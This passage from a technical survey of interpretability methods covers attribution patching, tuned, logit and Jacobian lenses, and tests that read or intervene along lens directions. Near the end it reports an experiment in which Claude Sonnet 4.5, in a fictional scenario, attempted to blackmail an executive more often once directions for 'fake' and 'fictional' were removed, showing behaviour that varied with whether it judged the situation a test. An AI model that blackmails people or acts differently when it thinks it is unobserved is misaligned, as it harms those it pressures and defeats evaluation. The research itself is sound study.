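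This explanation is a conjecture, and one result does not fit well with any account based on the shape of the path. On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.3% to 18.5%. More steps should normally reduce the error, so part of the discrepancy may come from numerical problems or a mismatch between what the two procedures measure.

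### Which estimates to distrust

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the original estimate:

R = |½ dᵀH d| / |∇M(a) · d|.

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the estimate.

Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head L4H11 in GPT-2, which is part of the IOI circuit that earlier researchers had identified. Exact patching measured an effect of 0.765 and ranked the head 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 was well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, so it correctly flagged the estimate as unreliable. But the true error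 was 3.4 times the estimate, which means the score understated the error by more than half.

Zhang and Wang tested how well the score detected estimates that were off by more than 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M. A badly estimated component had a higher score than a well-estimated one about 70% of the time. About 1,440 components scored above the threshold of 0.3. These included 89% of the bad estimates, with about 60 missed, but only 36% of the components above the threshold were bad, leaving some 920 false alarms. The score performed poorly mainly on components whose activations barely changed or whose effects were tiny. In every other quartile of activation change or effect size, it ranked bad estimates above good ones more than 97% of the time.

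This is a reasonable trade-off for a search that ends in exact patching, because a false alarm adds only one more run and only about 3% of the components below the threshold were badly estimated. The score is less useful for saving computation, because it needs the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction. Anyone who has that product can apply the correction without computing another, and then use the score to help choose which components need several steps or an exact patch.

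### Learning the error from exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use only first derivatives and correct their estimates using the errors they measure in a few exact patches. For a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, they patch 64 neurons chosen to represent estimates of all sizes. They add the median error of this sample to every unchecked estimate, then patch another 192 neurons with the largest estimates.

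A single shift helps because the errors are mostly in one direction. In roughly half of the cases, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign. The method lowered the error by 17 to 26% on three tasks, compared with using the same time for exact patches of the largest estimates alone. The shift has to come from a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on Gemma's IOI prompts.

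They also timed the alternatives on Gemma-2-9B. The derivative methods corrected 256 neurons per layer and left the other estimates unchanged. Here the error is the sum of the absolute errors in a layer divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | IOI error | IOI seconds per layer | Factual error | Factual seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
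| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One HVP step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five HVP steps | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight steps | 1.31% | 147.1 | 1.76% | 146.6 |
| Exact patches plus a common shift | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with five Hessian-vector product (HVP) steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches and the HVPs ran one at a time. Exact patching can therefore be faster and more accurate than derivative corrections when a researcher wants isolated effects for a limited set of components. Adding a common shift to every unchecked estimate makes the effect sizes more accurate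 but leaves the estimates in the same order, so it does little to find components that the gradient missed.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches per task on 50 prompts, averaged the error for each head, and used that average to correct the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this cut the error of the averages by 75% for one model and 79% for the other. Much of the average error is therefore consistent for particular heads, and one can learn it without knowing its cause, even though derivative corrections do little for individual factual prompts.

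The same procedure made the averages for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI 52% worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they patched heads on prompts where the estimate was large. A head's error on those prompts need not match its average error, and a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. They project that the successful corrections make up for the computation spent on the measurements after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

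### Robot models

Gradient estimates can be accurate on one model and inaccurate on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the layers that generate the movements. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, but for π0.5 it was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

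Attribution patching's worst errors in π0.5 were effects with the wrong sign. In four layers, it estimated effects between zero and 0.0013, while exact patching found clearly negative ones, as large as −0.35. Leaving these cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097. The rank correlation rose more, from 0.097 to 0.251, but still wasn't statistically significant. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output. But GR00T also has many such layers, and the two models differ in several other respects. The comparison therefore doesn't identify a cause, though it does show that researchers need a fresh sample of exact patches for each new model.

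### Variation between prompts and between methods

Exact effects vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact score of every edge in GPT-2 on many prompts for the same task. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

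An average over prompts can still be precise despite such variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But when a method selects edges by their averages, small changes in those averages can change which edges it keeps. Méloux and colleagues redrew the set of prompts 100 times and built a circuit from each set with integrated gradients. Across three models and three tasks, the number of edges shared by two circuits, divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged 0.56. At that ratio, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

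Changing the method had a larger effect. On Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants of the gradient method on a version of Llama-3.2-1B. Six produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. But these circuits had between 10 and 28 edges, and two had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit. Quite different circuits can therefore work about equally well, so it is risky to present any one of them as the model's mechanism. The instability they found on IOI is less informative, because those circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

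### What exact patching leaves out

Gradient estimates that perfectly matched the effects of single patches could still give a wrong explanation. In an example from *Whose Effect Is It?*, two versions of a film review differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word's position in an early layer changes the answer about half as much as patching all positions together, because the other word still affects the answer. Both results are exact, but neither measures how much the answer depends on the full difference between the reviews.

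Single patches also miss interactions between components, which can be strong. Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own second-order term in Qwen3-8B with the terms that pair it with other heads. The combined size of the pair terms (the root of their summed squares) was typically 5.8 times the head's own term among 32 heads, and 77 times among all 1,152. Pair terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the effect of a joint patch won't always differ greatly from what the single-head scores predict. Still, accurate scores for single heads provide little assurance about patching many of them together.

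Zhang and Wang describe a form of the HVP correction that saves compute by using one product for all components at once. Pair terms also complicate this form, because component i's part of the product contains H_ij d_j for every other component j as well as its own H_ii d_i. That part is therefore not the correction for patching i alone.

Every result also depends on the pair of prompts used. In *How to think about activation patching*, Nanda describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of which are active on any input. Some are very general, such as those that recognize that the text is in English. If both prompts are in English, patching between them can't reveal those circuits, even if the answer depends on them.

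The result can also change with the kind of alteration. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examine different metrics and corruption methods, including replacing a word and adding random noise to its vector. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of such noise in GPT-2 and found that the set of important edges changed with it. The overlap between circuits was most variable at a noise level of about 0.2. A component that matters for a small disturbance may not matter for a large one, and an exact patch measures only the effect of the disturbance the researcher chose.

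## Readout tests where the hidden intermediate step is known

Researchers can test a lens by asking a model questions that it should be able to answer only by first working out a particular concept, such as "Mars", and seeing whether the lens displays that word. This lets them check lens readouts, which they can't do by exact patching. Gurnee and colleagues used such questions to compare the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

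### Six families of prompts

The prompts fall into six families: multi-hop questions, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, association, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept, such as the value of a bracketed expression in an arithmetic problem or the planned rhyme in a couplet. Each concept is a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues chose one position in each prompt to look for it.

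A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. The fraction of concepts recovered is called pass@k. To get one number per lens, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Each concept's contribution then depends only on r, its best rank at any layer. If k runs from 1 to K, the contribution is

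1 − log r / log K.

With K = 1,000, for example, a concept whose best rank is 10 contributes 0.67, and one whose best rank is 100 contributes 0.33.

The expected intermediate step comes from the logic of the task, so a model might reach the right answer without computing it. In that case, a lens that doesn't show the step is accurate. Comparisons between the three lenses are therefore more informative than their absolute scores, since all three read the same activations.

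### From "color" to "Mars" to "red"

One multi-hop prompt concerns the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. In Gurnee and colleagues' numbering, layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. After the noisy early layers, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. At some layers its list also included "Mars", but ranked below predictions of the output.

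The tuned lens behaved the same way when the next token was of no interest. It gave the next letter for the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, and whitespace for a poem and a face drawn with keyboard characters. For the protein and the face, the J-lens produced a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens produced mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate how the other two lenses fail, so they don't show how often those failures happen.

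### Scores by family

The J-lens scored highest in all six families, modestly ahead of the logit lens on multi-hop questions and association and far ahead on the other four. The Mars prompt suggests why the multi-hop margin was small. Both lenses showed "Mars" somewhere in the upper layers, so both got credit, although only the J-lens was readable in lower layers.

The tuned lens performed worst, and it recovered almost none of the hidden steps in the association and poetry families. At the positions used in those two families, the next token is a full stop or a line break. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, so its list fills with punctuation, whatever else the activation represents.

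The size of the J-lens's lead depends on the model. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* ran the same six sets of prompts on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the J-lens again beat the logit lens on all six. This time its lead was large on multi-hop prompts (0.530 against 0.262) and tiny on poetry (0.039 against 0.031). Both lenses scored close to zero on poetry and association, possibly because such a small model doesn't compute these concepts at all.

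### The effect of counting the best layer

The layer where the entity linking a question's two steps is clearest varies between questions and models (*Making LLMs Say What They Think*, 2026), which is a good reason not to fix the layer in advance. But taking the best of many layers also makes chance hits more likely. Suppose a lens has a 5% chance at each layer of listing the target merely because it is related to the topic. Over 25 independent layers, the chance of at least one such hit is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Neighbouring layers give similar readouts, so the real increase is smaller.

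All three lenses get the same number of layers, but the scoring rule still favours a lens whose words change with depth, because it has no penalty for wrong words. A lens that gives many different words has more chances to name the intermediate than a tuned lens that puts "red" first at every layer. A score based on the best layer also hides differences between layers. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the J-lens ranked the intermediate higher than the logit lens did in 59.5% of cases at its best layer, but in only 15.8% of cases in the early layers.

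Gurnee and colleagues ran one useful control in a different experiment, where they told the model to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence. They again counted a hit at any layer, and also at any position. Without the instruction, the target almost never ranked first, so the J-lens rarely puts a given unrelated word first. But on two of the three tasks, mentioning the target in the prompt was enough to put it first at some layer and position on most trials. The six families avoid this problem because their intermediates don't appear in the prompts. Related words in the prompts may still have a similar effect, and a stricter test would count how often the J-lens puts "Mars" first when the question is about the third planet.

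The order in which concepts appear is stronger evidence than their presence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, whose intermediate values are 21 and 42 and whose answer is 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. A lens that listed loosely related numbers would not be expected to show them in this order. Patching experiments that didn't use the lens changed the answer at about the same depths.

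### Agreement with the model's next token

Gurnee and colleagues also compared each lens's output with the model's own next-token distribution, and the ranking reversed. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

They regard this as a feature of the J-lens, which they didn't design to anticipate the output. On the Mars prompt, the two goals conflict. Suppose the model eventually gives "red" a probability of 1, and at a middle layer a lens puts "Mars" first and gives "red" a probability of 0.1. The KL divergence is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the layer represents Mars, a correct readout is scored as a large error. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly uses J-lens readouts to describe what an activation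 disposes the model to say, not to measure the next-token distribution or show causal use. A poor score on next-token recovery, such as *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports, therefore doesn't by itself contradict the results on intermediates.

This defence is reasonable, but poor agreement with the next token isn't evidence for the J-lens, since a J-lens computed with a programming error would also agree poorly. If good agreement isn't the goal either, the only readout evidence left is whether the lens recovers intermediate steps, and testing that requires knowing the steps beforehand. A researcher auditing a model for unknown concepts can't run that test. No single score can therefore show that a lens is faithful. Gurnee and colleagues also rely on interventions, in which J-lens directions had larger effects than those of the other two lenses.

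The two measures do not always conflict. Yan and colleagues applied both to variants of the J-lens on Qwen3-8B. For next-token prediction, they counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the last layer, ranked the true next token first. For intermediates, they used the top-ten count described earlier.

| Pairs of positions in the average | Layers predicting the next token | Intermediate count |
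|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 20% by energy | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping only the top 20% of pairs improved next-token prediction and showed intermediates in more places, while removing same-position pairs made both measures worse. The variants that kept only same-position pairs, the top 50% of pairs, or the top 1% of pairs predicted the next token better but showed intermediates in fewer places. A J-lens that predicts the next token less well is therefore not necessarily better at showing intermediates.

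### Where the lenses agree with one another

Researchers can also compare two lenses without knowing the hidden intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between two lenses' vectors for each token, averaged it over the vocabulary, and compared the lenses' readouts on ordinary text.

In the first third of the network, no two lenses gave similar readouts, even though the token vectors of the logit and tuned lenses had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The cosine compares only the linear parts of the lenses, and almost all of the disagreement came from the tuned lens's constant term, which was also the source of its early advantage. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's readout does not depend on its input at these depths. That is slightly too strong, since the activation still affects the readout through the lens's matrix.

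In these early layers, the J-lens's vectors occupied only a small part of the available dimensions and were nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. Between about layers 38 and 58, their similarity to the logit lens's vectors rose from near zero to around 0.7. Even at a similarity of 0.7, the two lenses can rank different words first, and their readouts still differed greatly across these layers. This is also where the J-lens most often showed concepts that the logit lens missed.

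From layer 62 to layer 92, the logit lens's readouts moved steadily closer to the J-lens's, while the tuned lens's still differed from both. In the last few layers, all three agreed on the next token. With few layers left, the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity matrix, so the J-lens approaches the logit lens whether or not the readout is right. Their agreement in late layers is therefore not independent confirmation of either.

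### Regression and derivatives

Nanda argues that the tuned lens gives answers early because it uses regression, which also captures ideas that later layers add. On this argument, a derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny change, captures only what the activation already contains.

The earlier example of France and Paris supported this argument for a later layer that works like a switch, but not for one that adds Paris in proportion to France. Even with a switch, the argument depends on how activations are distributed. In that example, the strength of France was always 0 or 2, so it was never near the threshold of 1. Suppose instead that it follows a standard normal distribution, and that crossing the threshold still adds 5 units of Paris. If the switch is very steep but smooth, its slope is close to zero for most activations and enormous for the few near the threshold. The average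 slope is 5 times the probability density at 1:

5 × 0.242 = 1.21.

The regression slope is the average of France's strength times the amount of Paris added, which is also 5 × 0.242 = 1.21. It must match the average Jacobian, because Yan and colleagues show that the two are equal for normally distributed activations. France has a slope of 1, since the residual stream carries it forward unchanged. Both maps therefore rank Paris above France whenever France is present. Averaging captures the later inference of Paris, which most of the individual derivatives leave out.

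Slopes that are steep in only a few prompts may not matter much in practice. When Gurnee and colleagues computed the J-lens with the median over prompts instead of the mean, to reduce the influence of rare extreme values, the recovery scores changed little. This is only weak evidence, because each prompt's Jacobian is already an average over many positions.

The lens comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using regression instead of differentiation. The tuned lens targets the next token and has a constant term, whereas the J-lens includes effects on later positions and has no constant term. The next-token target is enough to explain why the tuned lens fails on poetry and association. A cleaner test of Nanda's argument would compare the J-lens with a least-squares map that has the same target layer and positions and no constant term.

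The template lens partly tests Nanda's account, because it is also fitted to predict upcoming words. It sometimes shows the answer too early, as the account predicts. But on 50 multi-hop prompts with single-token intermediates, Gurnee and colleagues found that it recovered somewhat more of the intermediates than the J-lens did. A map fitted to data can therefore still show intermediates. The prediction target and the texts used for fitting probably matter at least as much as whether the map is fitted.

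### When a prediction becomes readable

When a lens shows the answer early, the model may already have worked it out. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-4B-it had to reason step by step about a question that starts from an Australian landmark and has the answer "Canberra". At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, and the logit lens from layer 27. The landmark is outside Canberra, so the lenses weren't just showing the city where it stands. Neither lens is trained on the model's answers, so this is better evidence of an early answer than a tuned-lens readout would be. On the Mars prompt, by contrast, the tuned lens gave "red" well before the other two lenses did, so its early answer was more likely a good guess.

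The tuned lens is better suited to finding out when a prediction becomes readable. Belrose and colleagues designed it for this, treating each layer as an update to the model's prediction and tracking that prediction across layers. They used these trajectories to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input), often with near-perfect accuracy. They also found that the prediction tends to stabilize in later layers for examples that took many training steps to learn. Neither result depends on using the lens to identify an intermediate concept.

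Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the tuned lens on sequences for which they could calculate the right prediction, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. An ideal predictor tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far, and uses it to compute the probabilities of the next letter.

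Balcells and colleagues trained one set of tuned lenses on the correct next-letter probabilities. At most layers, these lenses came closer to the correct probabilities than the model's output did, so the activations contained more useful information than the output reflected. They acknowledge that a lens trained this way may use information that the model doesn't, so they trained a second set in the usual way, to match the model's output. Although these lenses never had access to the correct probabilities, their readouts in the early-to-middle layers were also closer to those probabilities than the final output was. Balcells and colleagues suggest that later layers may pull the prediction towards patterns learned from ordinary text.

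Part of this gain could come from how the lens is fitted. Suppose the correct probability of a letter is 0.8, and the model outputs 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, for reasons the middle-layer activation doesn't reveal. A tuned lens trained on these outputs does best by always giving 0.8, which is more accurate than the model. The lens's accuracy would then show that an affine map can extract a good prediction from the middle layer, but not that the model had formed that prediction there. Still, the lenses tended to be most accurate at the layers where a separate linear regression best recovered the belief state, so their accuracy probably reflects what those layers represent and not only that fitting averages out the model's errors.

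A tuned lens gives stronger evidence that a hidden step is present than that it is absent. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* trains tuned lenses on three models as part of its search for linking entities. Because this training favours the answer, a high rank for the linking entity is informative. An entity that doesn't rank highly may still be present but rank below the answer, as "Mars" ranked below "red".

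## Tests that intervene along lens directions

A lens can name the right concept by relying on a part of the activation that no later layer uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, that both equal 1 when the model has computed "Mars" and 0 otherwise. Later layers use only a. A map fitted to data can detect "Mars" from a, b or a mixture of the two. These maps all give the same words, so readout tests can't tell them apart. Setting b to 0 shows which maps rely on b, because their readouts change while the model's output stays the same.

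Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. They then swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. The model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The readout was correct in all four tasks, but only two of them depended on the directions behind it. The swap left the passage's own tokens unchanged, so the model could still get the language from them when it continued the text.

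### The tuned lens's two criteria

Belrose and colleagues set two criteria for the tuned lens in 2023. Directions that have a large effect on the lens's output should also have a large effect on the model's output, and an intervention should change both outputs in the same way.

To find the directions that matter to the lens, they erased directions one at a time. Erasing a direction v means replacing the activation's component along v with its average over the dataset. If r(h, v) is the resulting activation, the influence of v on a function f is the average of

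KL(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v))).

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" searches for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. It then erases each direction inside the model, at every position of a text, and measures the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, influence on the lens and influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

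No direction influenced the lens without also influencing the model, which is the most direct evidence that the lens doesn't rely on information the model ignores. The correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model is weaker evidence, because erasing a direction along which activations barely vary changes both very little. Erasing any direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, even when it had almost no effect on the lens, so the lens misses some of what the model uses.

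To test whether the outputs change in the same way, Belrose and colleagues took the part of an activation that lies in the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced it with the corresponding part from another text. Let Δq be the change in the lens's log probabilities and Δp the change in the model's, each shifted to have a weighted average of zero. The alignment is

Σ w Δq Δp / √(Σ w Δq² × Σ w Δp²),

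where the sums run over the vocabulary and w is the model's original probability for each token. This is a weighted cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two changes are proportional. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Because rank correlation and cosine similarity ignore scale, a lens could pass both tests while predicting effects ten times too large. The tests also use the directions that most affect the lens's output as a whole, so they don't show whether the lens's direction for a particular word, such as "Mars", affects the model's output.

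### A lens that keeps the model's MLPs

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces the optimal-constant-attention (OCA) lens, which replaces each later attention block's output at the last token with a constant vector. Training chooses the constants that keep the final output closest to the full model's. The later MLPs run as usual. Like the other lenses, the OCA lens can't bring in information from earlier positions after the layer being read. But it isn't linear, and it has far fewer parameters than the tuned lens because it learns one vector per later layer instead of a full matrix.

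On GPT-2 XL, the OCA lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 at about layer 35 of 48, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer. Li and Janson then erased directions from the activation and compared the effects on each lens with the effects on the model. They measured how well the effect sizes correlated and how similar the directions of the effects were. The OCA lens scored better on both measures at every layer, and other kinds of intervention gave similar results.

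Part of this advantage is built in, because the OCA lens and the model share MLPs, so a change that pushes an MLP unit past its threshold can affect both outputs. Li and Janson also suggest that a tuned lens may go wrong by relying on directions that merely predict what attention will add later. Changing such a direction alters the lens's prediction but not what attention adds. The OCA lens can't learn this shortcut, because its constants are the same for every input.

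The drawback of this lens is that it isn't linear, so it has no fixed direction for each word, and its readout doesn't split into a sum of parts. To find directions to erase, Li and Janson had to fit a linear approximation to the lens.

### Removing a direction

For each lens, Gurnee and colleagues took the direction for a word naming a hidden intermediate concept, set the activation's component along it to zero, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered outputs. On multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction caused a divergence about twice as large as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

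The divergence counts any change in the output, including general damage. Li and Janson point out that an ablation deletes information but can also insert false information, since the replacement value may match a different input or conflict with the rest of the activation. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2, they replaced whole attention heads and MLP blocks with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, this did 33% as much damage as using its average value and 11% as much as using zero. Most of the damage from zeroing a component therefore came from the replacement value, not from the loss of information. Single directions may behave differently from whole components, but zeroing an activation along one direction carries the same risk.

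### Swapping two concepts

A swap is a more specific test because it should produce a particular new answer. It exchanges the activation's coordinates along the two concepts' J-lens vectors and changes nothing else. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the activation is (5.6, 0.8, 2). This is 5 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 2). Exchanging the 5 and the 1 gives (4, 4, 2). The score for "spider" drops from 5.6 to 4, and the score for "ant" rises from 4 to 5.6.

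Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in this way in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. On 50 questions that required two factual steps, they replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often on all three models.

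Another experiment applied the same swap to different questions. If replacing France with China changes which country the model uses to answer, it should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the correct new answer. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, while none of the 48 number swaps worked. Swaps tended to fail when the original activation was only weakly aligned with the J-lens vector for the concept being replaced. This is expected, because a swap only exchanges the coordinates the activation already has.

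### Splitting a concept vector

These results don't show that J-lens directions are special, since other directions for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector by a nonnegative combination of 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

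The researchers tested the two parts by asking the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped the item it had chosen for another and counted how often the new item reached the top five outputs. In a similar experiment with two-step questions, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate step in different ways, split the average using 25 J-lens vectors, and counted how often the new answer ranked first.

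| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The test in the last row held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from the unmodified run. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, which suggests that the remainder works by leading later layers to write the new concept along J-lens directions. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place, which could itself stop the answer from changing.

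The naming result shows that J-lens directions have a much larger effect than the remainder for a change of a given size. Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the changes in that experiment to the same size, but the two parts of a vector normally differ in length. A part with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about 25% of its length, while the remainder has about 97%. Giving both the same length therefore strengthens the J-lens part nearly four times as much as the remainder, so the result doesn't show that 6 to 7% of the variance normally produces most of the effect.

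### Effects that follow from the definition

Because a J-lens vector is an average gradient, a small push along the vector for "rugby" must raise the score of "rugby" on average, whether or not the model represents the sport that way. The naming task measures almost exactly this effect, so the high success rate of pure J-lens vectors is unsurprising. Two-step questions are a stricter test because the expected answer differs from the word whose vector is used. For example, a push along the vector for "ant" should produce "6". On these questions, the gap between the J-lens part and the remainder is much smaller than in the naming task, with success rates of 61% and 28%.

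Even a two-step swap could work for a trivial reason if the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. If the intermediate's vector worked only because it contained part of the answer's vector, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier.

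An arithmetic experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gives stronger evidence. It used the problem from the readout tests, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, whose intermediate values are 21 and 42. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. If the vector for 63 had simply promoted a particular answer, it should have promoted the same one both times.

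In another experiment, removing a word's lens direction made the model more likely to say the word, the opposite of what the direction's definition suggests. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked the model to name a country that the sentence was not describing. When they removed the J-lens direction for "France" between 38 and 54% of the way through the network, the model wrongly named the implied concept about five times as often. The model had apparently been using this direction to avoid the word. Removing it closer to the output made the word less likely, as the definition suggests. A change of equal size along the direction for another concept in the same category affected avoidance much less.

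Experiments in which the model writes a long response are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive, and removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda notes that the intervention may only have made the model less likely to write those words. Writing that a situation is a test affects what the model writes afterwards, whatever it represented internally beforehand. The arithmetic swaps avoid this problem because the model answers without writing any reasoning.

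### Large changes and noisy directions

A swap can move an activation well beyond the range where a derivative is accurate, so the definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that a full swap will work. When a swap produces the predicted answer, the direction evidently still has the expected effect at that distance, since general damage would rarely change the answer from "8" to "6".

General damage to the model is a greater concern when a test measures only a loss of ability. In one such test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on multi-hop questions fell to near zero when they removed the directions over the widest range of layers. The same kind of removal disturbed most next-word predictions in ordinary text much less, so it didn't simply break the model.

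Failed swaps are harder to interpret, because some push in a useful direction but not far enough. In the experiment on countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the size of the change raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192.

Nanda expects errors in J-lens directions to do more harm in interventions than in readouts. For example, suppose a J-lens vector of length 1 consists of 0.8 of the true concept direction and 0.6 of an unrelated, perpendicular one. If an activation contains 5 units of the concept and none of the unrelated direction, its score along the vector is 4, which may be enough to rank the concept first. Removing the component along the vector subtracts only 3.2 units of the concept, leaving 1.8, and introduces an error of 2.4 units in the unrelated direction. Subtracting enough of the vector to remove the concept completely would increase that error to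 3.75 units.

None of the controls measures this error for individual vectors. The control with another concept's direction shows that an equally large change along a different direction doesn't have the same effect, but it doesn't separate the accurate and inaccurate parts of a J-lens vector. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a concept. For the number swaps, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

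### Pathways that are normally inactive

Even a successful intervention can identify the wrong direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens when a vector combines two unrelated directions: one that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

Their example is a small linear network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third. Because the second value is normally zero, the output is always x and comes entirely from the third value. If the input is 1 and we patch in the activation for an input of 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks completely successful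 even though it leaves the third value unchanged. It works by using the difference between the inputs in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to change the second value, which does.

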